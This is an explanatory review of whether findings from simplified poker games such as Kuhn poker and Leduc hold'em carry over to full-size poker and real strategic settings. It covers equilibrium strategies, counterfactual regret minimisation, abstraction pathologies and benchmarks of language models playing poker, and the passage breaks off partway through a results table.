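# Whether findings from simplified poker games generalise to complex strategic interactions and real-world settings

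## What are simplified poker games, and what would it mean for their results to generalise?

A simplified poker game is a version of poker with so few cards and bets that a computer, or a person working by hand, can work out exactly how to play it. Game theorists invented the first of these games to study bluffing. Computer scientists later used them to test game-playing programs, and researchers have recently given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The two standard examples are Kuhn poker, with three cards, and Leduc hold'em, with six.

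In a simplified poker game, a researcher who knows the correct strategy can measure every departure from it, which nobody can do for a wage negotiation or a price war. It is much less clear whether findings from such games hold in full-size poker, other games, markets and deployed AI systems. This matters in practice because people already draw the wider conclusions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) begins with the use of language models in negotiation and policymaking, reports experiments on an enlarged Kuhn poker and two other games, and ends with a warning about deploying such models in strategic work. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI company Anthropic has already had its model run a small shop and trade in an experimental marketplace, and cautions that skill at well-known games may not carry over to settings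 like these.

The hope that simplified poker can represent something larger is as old as the games. *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) describes the complexity of real poker as computational and presents its restrictions only as a way to shrink the numbers. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, went further in a conversation retold in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017). He remarked that real life "consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception", and that his theory was about games of that sort.

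### Two-player Kuhn poker

The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts one chip, the ante, into the pot and receives one card; the third card stays face down. The first player either checks, which means betting nothing, or bets one chip. If the first player bets, the second can fold and lose the ante, or call by adding a chip, in which case both show their cards and the player with the higher card takes the pot. If the first player checks, the second can also check, in which case they compare cards in the same way, or bet one chip, in which case the first player must fold or call and the hand ends. A player wins or loses two chips if someone calls a bet, and one chip otherwise.

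Several decisions have a clear best choice. A player should never call with the jack, which cannot win a showdown, or fold the king, which cannot lose one. Opening with a bet on the queen is also pointless, since the jack will fold and the king will call. The remaining questions are how often to bluff with the jack, bet with the king and call with the queen. An observant opponent could exploit a player who always did the same thing with each card, so in the solution, players choose at random with fixed probabilities.

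Let *a* be the probability that the first player bets with the jack. In equilibrium, *a* can take any value from 0 to 1/3, and it determines the rest of the first player's strategy. The first player bets the king with probability 3*a*, and always checks the queen, then calls a bet with probability *a* + 1/3. The second player has a single equilibrium strategy, which is to always bet or call with the king, never bet the queen but call with it one time in three, and bluff with the jack one time in three after a check.

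With these proportions, the opponent can't gain by calling more or less often. A second player who holds the queen and faces a bet knows that the bettor has a jack or a king. Since the bettor bets three times as often with a king as with a jack, the chance of a jack is *a*/(*a* + 3*a*), or 1/4. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips the rest of the time, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip, the ante.

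The same calculation from the bettor's side shows why bluffing is rational, without any appeal to nerve or reading faces. Against a correct opponent, a first player who checks the jack always loses one chip. If the player bets instead, a king calls and wins two chips. A queen folds two times in three, which gains the bettor one chip, and calls one time in three, which loses two, so the average against a queen is zero. Queen and king are equally likely, so the bluff returns −1 on average, the same as checking. Bluffing does better than checking against an opponent who folds the queen more often, and would return −1/2 if the queen always folded. The threat of a bluff also gives the second player a reason to call with the queen, and without those calls a bet with the king would never win more than the ante.

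The permitted range of *a* includes 0, so a first player can be in equilibrium without ever opening with a bet, even with the king. However, a first player who bets the king freely and never bets the jack is not in equilibrium.

Setting *a* = 0 also gives the quickest check on the value of the game. There are six possible deals, all equally likely. On average, the first player gets −1 with the jack against either card, +2/3 with the queen against the jack, −4/3 with the queen against the king, +4/3 with the king against the jack and +1 with the king against the queen. The six results add up to −1/3. Dividing by six gives the first player an average loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which comes from having to act first.

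### The terms, with Kuhn poker as the example

Kuhn poker is an imperfect-information game, meaning players do not see everything that has happened, such as the other player's card. An information set is all the situations a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. A first player with the queen starts in one information set, which covers the deals where the opponent has the jack or the king. Each player has two decision points for each of three cards, so the game has 12 information sets. A strategy gives a probability to every legal move at each of a player's information sets. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

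In a zero-sum game one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game, as Bowling and colleagues note, give the players the same average result, the value of the game. Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can win against a strategy beyond that value. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, write the exploitability of player *i*'s strategy σᵢ as

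ε(σᵢ) = v₋ᵢ(BR₋ᵢ(σᵢ), σᵢ) − v*₋ᵢ

Here v₋ᵢ is the opponent's average payoff, BR₋ᵢ(σᵢ) is the opponent's best response to the strategy, and v*₋ᵢ is the opponent's equilibrium payoff. Suppose a first player in Kuhn poker always bets the king, never bets the jack, and calls with the queen two times in three, the best calling rate given those two habits. A best-responding opponent folds the queen to every bet and wins 1/9 of a chip per hand instead of the equilibrium 1/18, so the strategy's exploitability is 1/18 of a chip per hand. Published figures are not always directly comparable, because a common measure called NashConv adds up the exploitability of both seats and is therefore twice as high when the same strategy is used in both.

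In a general-sum game, players can gain or lose together. For example, sellers in a market can all gain when prices rise. Collusion is coordination by some players that benefits them at the expense of others.

### Leduc hold'em, and how small these games are

Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) built Leduc hold'em in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, to keep the strategic elements of Texas hold'em in a game small enough for a computer to handle. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king in each of two suits. Both players ante one chip, receive one private card and bet. The dealer then turns up one shared card, and a second round of betting follows. Bets are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most one bet and one raise per round. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, a 2026 paper that uses the game, states that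 a player whose card matches the shared card wins, that otherwise the higher rank wins, and that equal ranks split the pot. The shared card is the important addition because it can turn a jack, the lowest card, into the best hand in the second round. Players therefore have to bet on what a hand may become, and each bet in the first round affects how they interpret bets in the second.

Researchers usually measure the size of a poker game by its number of information sets, since a complete strategy needs an instruction for each one. In the table, "heads-up" means two players, "limit" means that the rules fix the size of every bet, and "no-limit" means that a player can bet any whole number of dollars up to their entire stack. In the last column, hands that differ only in the names of the suits count as one.

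| Game | Cards in the deck | Betting rounds | Information sets | With equivalent suits merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 3 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Leduc hold'em | 6 | 2 | 936 | 288 |
| Heads-up limit Texas hold'em | 52 | 4 | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ | 1.38 × 10¹³ |
| Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em ($20,000 stacks, $100 big blind) | 52 | 4 | 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ | 2.76 × 10¹⁶⁰ |

The figures for hold'em come from *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013). For Leduc hold'em, Caen and colleagues give 936 and Bowling and colleagues give 288, and both are right. The betting has 6 decision points in the first round and 30 in the second, so counting every card separately gives 6 × 6 + 30 × 30 = 936, while counting only ranks gives 3 × 6 + 9 × 30 = 288.

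The number of information sets is a poor guide to how much two games differ strategically, so these numbers don't show that the step from Leduc to no-limit hold'em is hopeless. Johanson gives an example from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which in 2010 changed its no-limit game from a $2 big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) and $400 stacks to a $100 big blind and $20,000 stacks. A stack was worth 200 big blinds in both versions, but the number of possible game states rose from about 10⁵¹ to about 10¹⁶⁴ because players could choose among many more dollar amounts. Most of this growth added very little strategic complexity. Johanson doubts, for example, that a player gains much from distinguishing a $101 bet from a $99 one.

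### Three things that "it generalises" can mean

A finding from a simplified poker game can generalise in three ways: the effect may stay the same size, the things compared may rank in the same order, or the same mechanism may produce the result. Evidence for one of these may not support the others.

A result generalises in size if the effect is about as large elsewhere as it is in the small game. *Skill Issue* (2026) tests whether language models play equally well in different languages, using games that include Kuhn poker. In every language, one of the models, Google's Gemma, bet the king in at least 92.2% of its opportunities and the jack in at most 2.4%. In equilibrium, both players bet the jack a third as often as the king, so Gemma bluffed far too rarely given how often it bet the king. Language mattered most for the queen, which Gemma bet 41.6% of the time in Malay and 63.3% in Hebrew.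 Claiming that these results generalise in size would mean predicting that Gemma also bluffs with about 2% of its weakest hands in Texas hold'em, or that the gap between Malay and Hebrew is again about 22 percentage points.

There is good reason to doubt such predictions even before testing them, because the correct bluffing rate depends on the size of the bet. Suppose a player bets *b* chips into a pot of *p*, and the opponent's hand beats only a bluff. Calling risks *b* to win *p* + *b*, so the opponent is indifferent between calling and folding when bluffs make up *b*/(*p* + 2*b*) of all bets. That fraction is 1/4 for a bet of one chip into a pot of two, as in Kuhn poker, and 1/3 for a bet the size of the pot. The same bluffing rate is therefore a different error in a different game, and it means little on its own outside the game where it was measured.

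A finding carries over in order when the systems or methods that do best in the small game also do best elsewhere, even if the margins differ. The most direct evidence so far comes from Shadarevian and colleagues, who wrote a program that generates new two-player betting games, a family that includes Kuhn and Leduc poker. Twelve language models played more than 40,000 matches on 50 of the generated games, and their ranking predicted results on games they had not yet played. The rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.96 on ten new betting games (1 would be perfect agreement) and 0.83 on ten generated games without betting. The researchers then built six games of other kinds: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. Ten models played these, and the correlation with the original ranking was between 0.66 and 0.88 for each game and 0.95 for the six together. It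 was still 0.90 after the researchers allowed for general ability as measured by a popular leaderboard, although with so few models the uncertainty runs from 0.34 to 1.00. A game's distance from Kuhn or Leduc poker did not help to predict how well it reproduced the ranking.

This is encouraging, with some limits. The same engine produced all the games, and every match was a single deal between two players with no memory of earlier deals. The models also differed widely in strength, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Shadarevian and colleagues do not rank the top six models on the hardest games. Their results are therefore much better evidence that a model weak at betting games will be weak at other strategic games than they are a basis for choosing between two leading models. The gap between the best and worst models also varied, from 3.3 chips per game over all fifty games to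 5.6 on the eight hardest. Higher stakes explain part of the difference, but the gap still grew by about a third after the researchers corrected for them.

Small games can also fail to rank the strongest models. On 27 generated games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve exactly, the five leading models broke even against equilibrium play, and only the weaker ones lost. The games where models differ most were too large to solve. Fewer and fewer games are both hard enough to separate the strongest current models and easy enough to solve for exact measurement.

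A finding carries over in mechanism if it has the same cause in both settings. The formula for bluffs is an example from theory. The right rate changes from game to game, but the reason for it is always that the bettor must keep the opponent indifferent between calling and folding. For language models, the clearest candidate is a fault that Sobotka and colleagues describe, in which models make poor use of information they have encoded. They trained simple classifiers to read a model's internal activity while it played an enlarged Kuhn poker with three players, twenty cards and up to three rounds of betting. The classifiers recovered an opponent's hidden card more accurately than the model did when asked directly. The researchers estimated that acting optimally on the decoded information would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games.

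Sobotka and colleagues found the same break between information and action in repeated two-by-two matrix games and in The Chameleon, a word game in which one player hides a secret identity. The one exception was that the models named the secret word in The Chameleon better than the classifiers did, which the researchers attributed to the cruder method they had to use for words. A fault that appears in three such different games is better evidence of a general weakness than any single bluffing rate. However, the evidence covers only open-weight models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot inspect the internal activity of the leading commercial systems. If a model played well in full-size poker, its results alone would not show whether it had overcome the fault or was compensating for it.

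### What small poker leaves out

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) repeats the usual argument for using Kuhn and Leduc poker as benchmarks, which is that they keep poker's core difficulties of hidden information, sequential decisions and chance. Both games do share these features with Texas hold'em, but bargaining, pricing and most other work that people may hand to AI systems also have features that no version of poker contains.

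Real-world settings can differ from poker in allowing open-ended action. A player in Kuhn poker never has more than two legal moves, and even in no-limit hold'em, with up to 20,000 bet sizes, all the legal moves can be listed. A negotiator can propose a clause that nobody at the table had thought of, and a seller can change the product instead of the price. It is hard to define a bluffing rate for such a negotiator, because no move corresponds neatly to betting with the jack in Kuhn poker.

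The research versions of poker also have no free conversation. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) groups poker with auctions and the prisoner's dilemma as games centred on choices, and treats games centred on communication as a separate class. A bet is a signal, but it puts chips at risk and has a narrow meaning. Language models mainly produce words, which put no chips at risk and can be used to promise, threaten or explain. A model that almost never bluffs when betting could still mislead in conversation, and its betting record would not show this.

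Lasting relationships are missing from these games because in a two-player zero-sum game neither side has anything to offer the other in return for restraint. Two firms that deal with each other for years, by contrast, can reward good conduct, punish bad conduct and protect a reputation. People do play many hands of poker against the same opponent, and Southey and colleagues developed ways to learn an opponent's habits and exploit them. They had to assume that the opponent's strategy stayed fixed, which they called unrealistic, but even if the opponent adapts, the two players' interests remain opposed.

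That absence of shared gains is the largest gap, because the standard ways of judging a strategy depend on it. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, and exploitability measures how far a player falls short of it. A general-sum game may have several equilibria, some better for the players than others, and a player who follows one while their partner follows another can do badly without having made any identifiable mistake. Two-player poker also excludes collusion, because there is no third player to exploit. Collusion becomes possible with three or more players, but strong strategies are then in general much harder to compute, as Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*.

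Finally, everyone at a poker table knows the rules. Both players in Kuhn poker know which three cards are in the deck, which moves are legal and what each outcome pays, and each knows that the other knows. The only hidden information is which card the opponent holds. A buyer haggling over a house does not know what the seller would accept, whether another bidder exists or whether the seller wants to sell this year. Sobotka and colleagues come closer to the buyer's situation in one of their matrix-game experiments, where a model has to infer from an opponent's moves which of several payoff tables that opponent is playing for.

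## Do methods that work on small poker games work on large games?

Full-size two-player poker differs from Kuhn poker mainly in size. In both games, the players have opposed interests and the rules are fully known. Full-size poker is therefore a clean test of whether a method developed on a small game also works on a large one. Most strong poker programs are based on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which learns to play by repeatedly calculating how much better each move would have done. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced CFR.

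### CFR on one decision in Kuhn poker

A first player holding the jack must decide whether to bluff. CFR plays the game against itself in rounds, and in round 1 both players choose every legal move with equal probability. A bet with the jack therefore wins one chip half the time and loses two chips half the time, for an average of −1/2. A check averages −5/4, because the jack loses every showdown and the player, still choosing at random, calls half of the opponent's bets. The current strategy, which bets and checks equally often, averages −7/8. The regret for a move is what it would have earned minus what the current strategy earned, so the regret is +3/8 for betting and −3/8 for checking.

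The next step is regret matching. CFR adds up each move's regrets over all rounds so far, ignores moves whose total is negative, and chooses among the rest in proportion to their totals. If no total is positive, it chooses at random. After round 1 only betting has a positive total, so in round 2 the player always bets the jack. But the opponent, following the same rule, now calls every bet with the queen or king, so the bluff loses two chips when a check would have lost one. This adds one chip to the regret for checking. The totals are now 3/8 for betting and 5/8 for checking, so in round 3 the player bluffs with probability 3/8.

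| Round | Probability of betting the jack | Value of betting | Value of checking | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −5/4 | 3/8 | −3/8 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| 3 | 3/8 | −2 | −1 | −1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | | | | |

The strategy in any single round can be poor, and the strategies tend to cycle. Once a player stops betting with the jack, the opponent does better by folding the queen, and that makes bluffing profitable again. CFR therefore returns the average of its strategies over all rounds. After four rounds, the average bluffing rate with the jack is 15/32, still above the equilibrium maximum of 1/3, but with more rounds the average settles into the equilibrium range.

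For decisions later in a hand, CFR multiplies each round's regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent would have led to that decision if the player had tried to reach it. This counterfactual weight gives the method its name. In round 2, for example, the first player bets with every card, so the second player's decisions after a check have a weight of zero and the regrets for those decisions do not change.

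### What the mathematics guarantees

CFR treats every information set as a small problem of its own. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this is safe, because a player's regret over the whole game can never exceed the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. A program that lowers regret at each decision separately therefore lowers it for the whole game. They also proved how fast this happens. After *T* rounds, player *i*'s average regret satisfies

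Rᵢ ≤ Δᵢ · |Iᵢ| · √|Aᵢ| / √T

Here Δᵢ is the difference between the player's best and worst possible payoffs, |Iᵢ| is the number of the player's information sets, and |Aᵢ| is the largest number of moves available at any of them. The bound grows in proportion to the number of information sets and shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds.

In Kuhn poker, payoffs range from −2 to +2 and each player has six information sets with two moves each, so the bound on average regret after T rounds is about 34/√T. Guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.01 chips takes about 11.5 million rounds. In Leduc hold'em, a player can win or lose up to 13 chips and has 468 information sets with up to three moves each. The bound is about 620 times as high, so the same guarantee takes about 385,000 times as many rounds.

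*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) notes that CFR converges much faster in practice than the bound behind these figures. When Zinkevich and colleagues solved simplified versions of hold'em of different sizes, the number of rounds they needed grew only in proportion to the number of information sets, whereas the general bound allows it to grow with the square of that number. They also derived a tighter bound for poker that does not depend on how finely the simplified game divides the cards.

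Low regret guarantees an approximate equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. In these games, if each player's average regret is below ε, the average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain more than 2ε by changing strategy. The proof depends on one player's gain being the other's loss. Neither the proof nor the guarantee holds in games with more than two players or games where both players can gain.

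### From toy games to professional opponents

Heads-up limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, and in 2007 no computer could store regrets for all of them. Zinkevich and colleagues used abstraction: they solved a smaller game that merged similar situations, then used its solution in the real one. In each of the four betting rounds, they sorted hands into ten equal groups, using a measure of strength that favours hands whose prospects are still uncertain. This left 5.73 × 10⁷ information sets. They also sampled one deal at a time, so each iteration of CFR visited only 18,496 of the smaller game's roughly 1.65 trillion states. Two billion iterations took less than 14 days on four processors.

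The resulting strategy would lose at most 2.2 millibets per hand on average to an opponent confined to the same simplified game. A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet size, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 per hand. Nobody could yet compute a best response in real hold'em, so Zinkevich and colleagues had their programs play one another. The version with ten groups beat those with eight, six and five by 6, 14 and 20 millibets per hand respectively, which suggested that a more detailed abstraction gives a stronger player.

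Researchers also added search during play. In *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games*, Gilpin and Sandholm (2007) built a limit hold'em program that used linear programming, an older way to compute equilibria. It followed a precomputed strategy for the first two betting rounds. When the fourth shared card appeared, the program estimated the players' possible hands from the betting so far and computed a new strategy for the rest of the game, usually in under a minute. Because it had to consider only the cards actually on the table, it could make finer distinctions between hands in the last two rounds, where the bets are twice as large.

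A change to CFR itself then made it possible to solve the full limit game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the new version, CFR+, resets every negative regret total to zero after each round. A move that did badly early on therefore recovers sooner. In the example above, checking the jack would start round 2 from 0 instead of −3/8, and the bluffing rate in round 3 would be 3/11 instead of 3/8. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to essentially solve heads-up limit hold'em, meaning that their strategy is extremely close to an equilibrium without being exactly one. It was the first imperfect-information game that people play competitively to be solved this closely.

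No-limit hold'em was still far too large for this approach. Libratus, which beat top professionals at the two-player game in 2017, and Pluribus, which reached superhuman play with six players in 2019, combined abstraction with search. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, each program used a version of CFR that samples parts of the game tree to compute a blueprint, a rough strategy for the entire game, and then solved smaller parts of the game more precisely during play. CFR's guarantee does not cover six players, so Pluribus worked without it.

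DeepStack, another heads-up no-limit program from 2017, added a learned value function. It looked only a few moves ahead and used a neural network to estimate what later positions were worth. ReBeL, a program from 2020, extended this approach. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), a collection of fast card-game simulators with baseline results, describes ReBeL as combining CFR with learned values, without using abstraction. ReBeL's network evaluates public belief states, which record how likely each player is to hold each hand given what both players have seen.

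CFR scaled from toy games to full poker, but in no-limit hold'em it needed blueprint strategies, search or learned values. Tests on Kuhn poker could not have shown which of these would work, because that game is small enough for a program to store and solve in full.

### How a better simplification can give a worse strategy

Abstraction relies on the assumption that the closer a simplified game is to the real one, the closer its solution is to the real game's equilibrium. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested this in Leduc hold'em, where they could measure exploitability exactly. They restricted what each player could see, solved the restricted game, and computed how much a best-responding opponent could win against the first player's strategy in the real game. They measured this in millibets per hand. A millibet in Leduc hold'em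 is a thousandth of two chips, so a player who always folded would lose 500 millibets per hand.

| What the player can see in the simplified game | What the opponent can see | Exploitability in real Leduc (millibets per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 0.0 |
| Own card, and whether the shared card matches it | Everything | 55.2 |
| Only whether the shared card matches | Everything | 219.3 |
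| As in the row below, but cannot tell jack from queen | Same as the player | 272.2 |
| Own card, and whether the shared card matches it | Same as the player | 359.9 |
| Everything | Own card, and whether the shared card matches it | 491.0 |

When both players in the simplified game could tell a jack from a queen, the resulting strategy was more exploitable than when neither could, at 359.9 millibets against 272.2. The most exploitable strategy in the table was for a player who saw everything, computed against an opponent who could not see the shared card's rank. Since a game can have several equilibria, the solver might have found a bad one. Waugh and colleagues therefore computed the least exploitable equilibrium of each simplified game, and the coarser game's was still less exploitable, at 272.2 millibets against 357.7.

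Allowing more bet sizes could also make the solution more exploitable. In a no-limit version of Leduc with 12-chip stacks, Waugh and colleagues first allowed both players to bet only their entire stack. The solution was exploitable for 238.0 millibets per hand. Adding a pot-sized bet raised this to 373.3, but adding two more sizes lowered it to 94.0.

Waugh and colleagues explain the cause with a small zero-sum game. One player chooses row A or B, the other chooses a column, and each number is the amount the row player wins.

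| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player should choose B with probability 8/9, which guarantees an average of 5.33. Suppose a solver uses a simplified game in which the column player has only columns a and b. Any strategy that chooses B at least 5/8 of the time earns the maximum of 7 in that game. These strategies include the correct one, and even the worst of them guarantees 3.75 in the full game.

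Adding column c makes the simplified game more realistic. Column c gives the row player less when B is common, so the solver lowers the probability of B to 6/11 to balance columns b and c. But the simplified game still omits column d, so the solver doesn't account for it. In the real game, the column player can respond with d, which is worse for the row player than c and limits them to an average of 3.27.

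Giving the row player more options in the simplified game can also lead the solver to a worse strategy for the full game. If the simplified game contains only row B and column c, the solver must choose B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If row A is added, the solver chooses A because it earns 8 instead of 5 when the opponent cannot play column d. In the full game, the opponent can play d and hold the row player to 0.

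Giving the player more detail is safe in one case. Waugh and colleagues proved that it never makes the strategy more exploitable if the opponent keeps every option and all the information of the real game. The first three rows of the Leduc table follow this rule. This is rarely practical in full-size poker because leaving even one player unsimplified usually makes the game too large to solve.

Waugh and colleagues expected these failures to be common in larger poker games, because they were common in Leduc and the abstractions were of the same kinds that hold'em programs used. Johanson, Bowling and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, then developed a way to compute worst-case losses in full limit hold'em, which had previously been possible only in toy games. They found that the failures were uncommon there with the usual abstraction techniques.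 The Leduc results correctly showed that the failures can happen, but were a poor guide to how often they happen in the larger game.

### Do the best learning methods stay best?

Many current systems use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. The simplest approach to a two-player game is to let a network play against itself and make successful moves more likely. Policy gradient methods do this by directly adjusting the probabilities of moves, and the best known is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Researchers have long distrusted these methods in imperfect-information games because self-play can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the last but can itself be beaten.

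The usual remedy was to build neural versions of methods with proven guarantees, such as CFR, fictitious play and double oracle. In fictitious play, each side repeatedly learns the best response to the average of its opponent's past strategies. Double oracle adds best responses to a growing set of strategies and repeatedly solves the game restricted to that set.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, proposed that well-tuned generic policy gradients do at least as well as these specialised methods. They noted that each step of magnetic mirror descent, a newer policy gradient method with strong results, raises the expected payoff, keeps the strategy partly random and limits how much the strategy changes. PPO, a generic policy gradient method, has parts that serve the same purposes, so they saw no reason for it to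 do much worse.

To test this, Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five games much larger than Leduc hold'em, none of them poker. One is a version of liar's dice, in which players make increasingly high claims about how many of both players' hidden dice show a particular face. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players do not see each other's moves. The five games have between 6 million and 27 million information sets, compared with 936 in Leduc hold'em. The researchers tried seven algorithms on each game, using 50 combinations of settings and three random starts. They then ran each algorithm's five best combinations ten more times, for a total of 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

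None of the specialised methods outperformed the generic policy gradient methods. ESCHER, which is based on CFR, was uncompetitive in all five games, and the double-oracle method in most. NFSP, which is based on fictitious play, occasionally matched the policy gradient methods but usually did worse. The three policy gradient methods performed about equally well. Direct matches between the trained players gave similar results.

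Rudolph and colleagues consider small games such as Leduc hold'em unsatisfactory for comparing these methods. Of the 24 earlier papers they list, 18 measured exact exploitability in Leduc, and the largest game with an exact measurement had 24,576 information sets. In Leduc, a network repeatedly sees the same few hundred situations and needs to play each one almost exactly right. In a large game, it has to play reasonably well in situations that are mostly new to it. These tasks require different abilities, so how methods rank in Leduc is weak evidence of how they would rank in a large game.

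Rudolph and colleagues suspect that policy gradients have a poor reputation mainly because of bad tuning. The policy gradients did best when the entropy coefficient, which preserves randomness, was between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. A researcher who used those defaults could have found PPO weak in a game of any size. The results give more reason to doubt the old ranking than to accept a new one. Rudolph and colleagues stress that they tested only one member of each specialised family, that four of their five games are similar, and that longer training might change the order.

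In BluffJAX, Reddi and colleagues trained PPO and another standard method on Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, with and without NFSP's technique of learning an average strategy. The versions with NFSP's technique were less exploitable in both games, while plain PPO tended to oscillate. This seems to contradict the results from the large games, but Reddi and colleagues added NFSP's technique to PPO, whereas Rudolph and colleagues tested the original NFSP, which uses a different learning method. To separate the effect of game size from the effects of tuning and algorithm design, someone would have to run the same carefully tuned algorithms on Leduc and on the large games.

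A method that works in Kuhn poker can fail even in Leduc hold'em. Reddi and colleagues also tested Deep CFR, which replaces CFR's table of regrets with neural networks that estimate them. After 100 iterations it had nearly converged in Kuhn poker, but it struggled in Leduc. They conjecture that cutting off Leduc's relatively shallow game tree may exaggerate the networks' errors. A simpler possibility is that Deep CFR had too few samples in Leduc, since every algorithm had the same budget of 10 million in both games, although Leduc has 78 times as many information sets.

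In heads-up Texas hold'em, Reddi and colleagues tested methods against a copy of ReBeL. The two methods with NFSP generally lost to it, despite training on twice as many samples. Reddi and colleagues attribute ReBeL's strength to its use of CFR to search ahead, which requires a model of the game's rules that the other methods lack. The test did not include a tuned policy gradient without NFSP, and it favours ReBeL because the opponent was another copy of it. Still, the result suggests that CFR remains valuable in large poker games when a program can search during play, even though neural versions of CFR without search have done badly elsewhere.

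### Size, order and mechanism

The size of an effect in a small game does not carry over to larger games. A strategy's exploitability of 2.2 millibets in a simplified version of hold'em did not show how exploitable it was in the full game, and Deep CFR's near-perfect play in Kuhn poker did not predict its performance even in Leduc.

Rankings hold up better for tabular methods, which store a separate entry for every information set. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a CFR variant a language model helped to design had the lowest exploitability in 15 of 18 games and was among the top three in all of them. The pattern also holds in much larger games. Rudolph and colleagues ran several tabular methods for 512 iterations on three of the hidden-move board games. Fictitious play was exploitable for 0.10 to 0.29, ordinary CFR for 0.01 to 0.03,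 and discounted CFR, which gives less weight to early regrets, for about 0.001 or less. Magnetic mirror descent, one of the policy gradient methods that did well among neural methods, was exploitable for about 0.14 and 0.20 in two of these games, by an approximate measure. CFR is therefore still far more accurate when the table fits in memory, but no ranking of neural methods from Kuhn or Leduc has yet proved reliable.

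Lowering regret separately at each decision is the mechanism that has carried over best from small games to large ones. It works for the same reason in a game with 12 information sets as in one with 10¹⁴, and it produces bluffs in both without any instruction to deceive. In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) found that a method with a quite different basis also bluffs. They trained CFR, a regret-minimising algorithm, against a deep Q-network, which learns the expected payoff of each move, in Leduc hold'em with a 52-card deck. Both raised with weak hands. CFR did so more often, but opponents folded to about the same share of each program's bluffs, and the researchers concluded that bluffing comes more from the game than from the algorithm. However, neither program had converged, and the researchers' simpler test counted any raise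 with an unpaired card below a ten as a bluff, so some of these raises may have been mistakes.

CFR's guarantee requires two players with opposed interests, however many cards the game has. It also applies only to programs that minimise regret. A language model asked to play poker does not normally do this, so CFR's success in full hold'em is no reason to expect the model to play well.

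## Does a language model's play in small poker predict its play in full poker?

A language model plays poker by reading a text description of the cards and the betting so far, then giving a move, usually after writing out some reasoning. Only testing can show whether a model that does well in Leduc hold'em also does well in Texas hold'em.

In an early test, a 2023 system called Suspicion-Agent prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to reason about what its opponent was thinking while it played Leduc. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* recounts that GPT-4 did better than NFSP, the neural method based on fictitious play, but worse than CFR+. This was a notable result for a model that nobody had trained for the game, but it did not show that GPT-4 played poker well, because a player can beat a program like NFSP by exploiting its mistakes, while CFR+ makes almost none in Leduc.

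GPT-4 played the full game badly. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had it play 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against a program that plays close to equilibrium. It lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, while a player who folded every hand lost 65. The comparison with the Leduc test is rough, because the prompts differed and Provost and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 to think about its opponent's thinking. Even so, beating a neural program in Leduc did not mean that GPT-4 could play hold'em well.

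### Eight models in two games

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* compares the games more directly, since the same eight models played both Leduc and heads-up limit hold'em. In each game, every model played 100 games against each of four programs, using 50 deals and then the same 50 with the seats swapped. Three opponents were the same kind of program in both games: a deep Q-network, NFSP, and DMC (another method that learns by self-play). The fourth was CFR+ in Leduc and Deep CFR in limit hold'em, where CFR+ needed too much computation.

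The table gives each model's average result in chips per 100 games. The last two columns leave out the fourth opponent, which changed between the games.

| Model | Leduc, four opponents | Limit hold'em, four opponents | Leduc, three opponents | Limit hold'em, three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +14.0 | −46.7 | +26.7 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4o | +9.0 | −71.2 | +14.7 | −39.3 |
| o4-mini | −2.6 | −42.2 | −0.8 | −17.3 |
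| Qwen2.5-72B | −9.1 | −44.6 | −3.8 | −40.3 |
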